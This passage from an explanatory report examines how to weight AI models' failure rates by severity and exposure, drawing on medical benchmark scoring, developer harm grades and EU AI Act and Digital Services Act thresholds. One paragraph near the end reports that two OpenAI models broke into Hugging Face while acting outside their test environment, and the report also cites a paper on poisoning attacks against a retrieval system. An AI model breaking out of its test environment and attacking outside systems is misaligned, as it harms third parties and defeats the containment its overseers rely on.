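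*First, do NOHARM* (2025), a test of AI models in medical consultations, uses a steeper scale. Experts rated the possible actions in each case, and the score counts a mild harm as 1, a moderate one as 8 and a severe one as 24. The researchers chose these multipliers by trying many combinations and keeping the one that gave the most stable ranking of models. Stability is useful for ranking models, but it doesn't establish that one severe harm to a patient is as bad as 24 mild ones, so the multipliers can't simply be reused to estimate expected harm.

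Developers' harm grades have the same limitation. OpenAI's four grades rank answers by severity but don't define how many "low" answers equal one "high" answer. They do provide evidence that severity varies with a model's training. Failures by models trained to give safe partial answers tended to be less severe than failures by models trained to refuse, partly because the answers contained less actionable detail. Severity figures therefore need updating with each new model, as failure rates do.

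Some developers also assign danger levels to whole models to decide which safeguards each model needs. An analyst can use these levels to choose which models to include for a given kind of misuse, for example those able to help with a serious cyberattack. The levels can't supply the 10, 3 and 1 in the example, because the distance between two levels has no fixed size. A model can also have a high level for one danger and a low level for another, but a single severity weight would cover both.

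### Legal criteria that use reach and capability

Two European Union laws sort AI services or models by how much harm they might do. These categories look usable as risk weights because lawmakers have already decided which services deserve more attention.

The AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can serve many different tasks, and imposes extra duties on those with "systemic risk". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* defines this as a risk that is specific to capabilities at the level of the most advanced models and has a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, rights or society. The definition therefore requires advanced capabilities but not wide reach, since harm can also make the impact significant.

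A model can enter this class in two ways, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The law presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission adds that a model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive in such a designation. A developer may argue that its model doesn't belong in the class despite passing the threshold. If the argument fails, the developer must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

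The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine breaches since 2 August 2026, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. An amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that it did not defer the duties for general-purpose models.

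The Digital Services Act assigns its strictest duties by reach alone. They fall on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population. The European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) describes these as the services with the widest reach "and therefore the most potential for impact". After the law's first 18 months of application, the European Commission's *Report on the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025) found the threshold adequate for identifying services that may cause harm across society.

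On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, and also designated the platforms Reddit and Roblox. All three have until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's press release *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. They are now in the law's top tier, although their user numbers differ greatly. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* reports about 159 million users for ChatGPT's search function, 57.2 million for Reddit and 46.6 million for Roblox.

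A legal threshold only determines who has certain duties, so it isn't a weight. ChatGPT's search function has more than three times as many users as Roblox, but both are above the threshold. A service with 44 million users would be below it, so an analyst who used the legal class as a weight would give that service a weight of zero. Lawmakers can accept such an abrupt cutoff because a duty either applies or it doesn't, but an average doesn't need one.

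The effect on the three-model example depends on the law. Suppose only A has enough users to pass a reach threshold, while A and B both pass a training threshold. Averaging over the legal class set by reach gives A's 2%, and averaging equally over the class set by training gives 6%. Both averages leave out C, although it matters most to someone looking for a compliant model. Multiplying usage by a severity factor based on the training class would be less crude, but it would still treat A and B as equally dangerous. It could also count reach twice if a regulator had put a model in that class partly because of its reach.

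The user counts reported for a legal threshold can be more useful than the threshold itself. The Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines to publish their average monthly EU users every six months. This gives researchers regular counts under one legal definition, which AI companies' voluntary announcements don't provide. But these counts differ from exposure to a model. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that ChatGPT's 159.1 million EU search users are only some of its EU users, since many conversations never involve a web search.

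The designation may eventually produce better exposure data. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that researchers approved under the law can request data from OpenAI to study risks to society. With counts of requests by topic and model, they could directly estimate exposure to medical questions, for example. Incident reports under the AI Act could show how much harm particular failures did, if the authorities published enough detail.

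### Objections to risk weights

Severity scores are judgements, and critics can reasonably ask why a researcher's opinion about harm should affect a measurement. But leaving severity out is also a judgement, because it treats a harmful answer as equally bad whichever model gives it. That is reasonable if all the answers concern minor matters or the models have similar abilities, but it is a poor assumption if one model can write a working cyberattack and another can't. Researchers can report both a weighted score and one with all weights set to 1, as SecCodeBench-V2 does, so that readers can compare the two judgements.

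A stronger objection is that severity scores can decide the result. In the three-model example, the order of the severities matters more than their exact size:

| Severities of A, B and C | Risk-weighted rate |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 3.0% |
| 3, 2, 1 | 2.6% |
| 10, 3, 1 | 2.3% |
| 24, 8, 1 | 2.3% |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4.1% |
| 1, 8, 24 | 8.7% |

A steeper severity scale hardly changes the rate when the most popular model is also the most dangerous, but if the least popular model is the most dangerous, moving from a scale of 1, 2, 3 to NOHARM's 1, 8, 24 more than doubles it. If an analyst knows only that no severity is more than ten times another, the rate must lie between 2.1% and 7.3%, however the models rank by danger. That range is wide, but it excludes the equal-weighted rate of 14%.

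Severity weights, like usage weights, change the average only if they are related to the failure rate, so even extreme weights can change it little. With severities of 10, 3 and 1, the risk-weighted rate is 0.74 points below the usage-weighted mean, even though A's severity is ten times C's.

The same holds for weights on test questions. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) gave questions about building rules a weight of 3 if they concerned life safety, 2 if they concerned compliance and 1 otherwise. It found that the weights changed the error rate by about 4%, while the largest possible change was about 17%. Errors were only slightly more common on safety questions. The result comes from one fairly flat scale and one subject, so it doesn't show that severity weights are harmless elsewhere. But any study with severity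 weights could easily report both the actual and the largest possible change.

Another objection is that weighting by risk can leave out models that nobody outside the company uses. If exposure means a share of public users, an unreleased model has zero exposure and therefore zero expected harm, however dangerous it is. Yet such models can act on real systems before release. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the platform Hugging Face while acting outside their test environment (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

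The formula can include unreleased models if exposure covers every occasion on which a model could do harm. For a model under test, the unit of exposure might be a test run in which it can use tools or reach the internet. Suppose a developer runs an unreleased model D ten times while the public sends the 1,000 harmful requests in the example. If each run has a 1% chance of an incident that does 1,000 units of harm, D adds 10 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 100 units to the 210 from A, B and C. D then accounts for almost a third of the total.

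Figures on testing are much harder to obtain than traffic shares, because outsiders rarely know how many test runs a developer makes or what the model could reach during them. The AI Act partly addresses this problem by requiring developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the training threshold, which can happen before the model has any users. The Digital Services Act has no equivalent, since a service enters its top tier only after reaching 45 million people.
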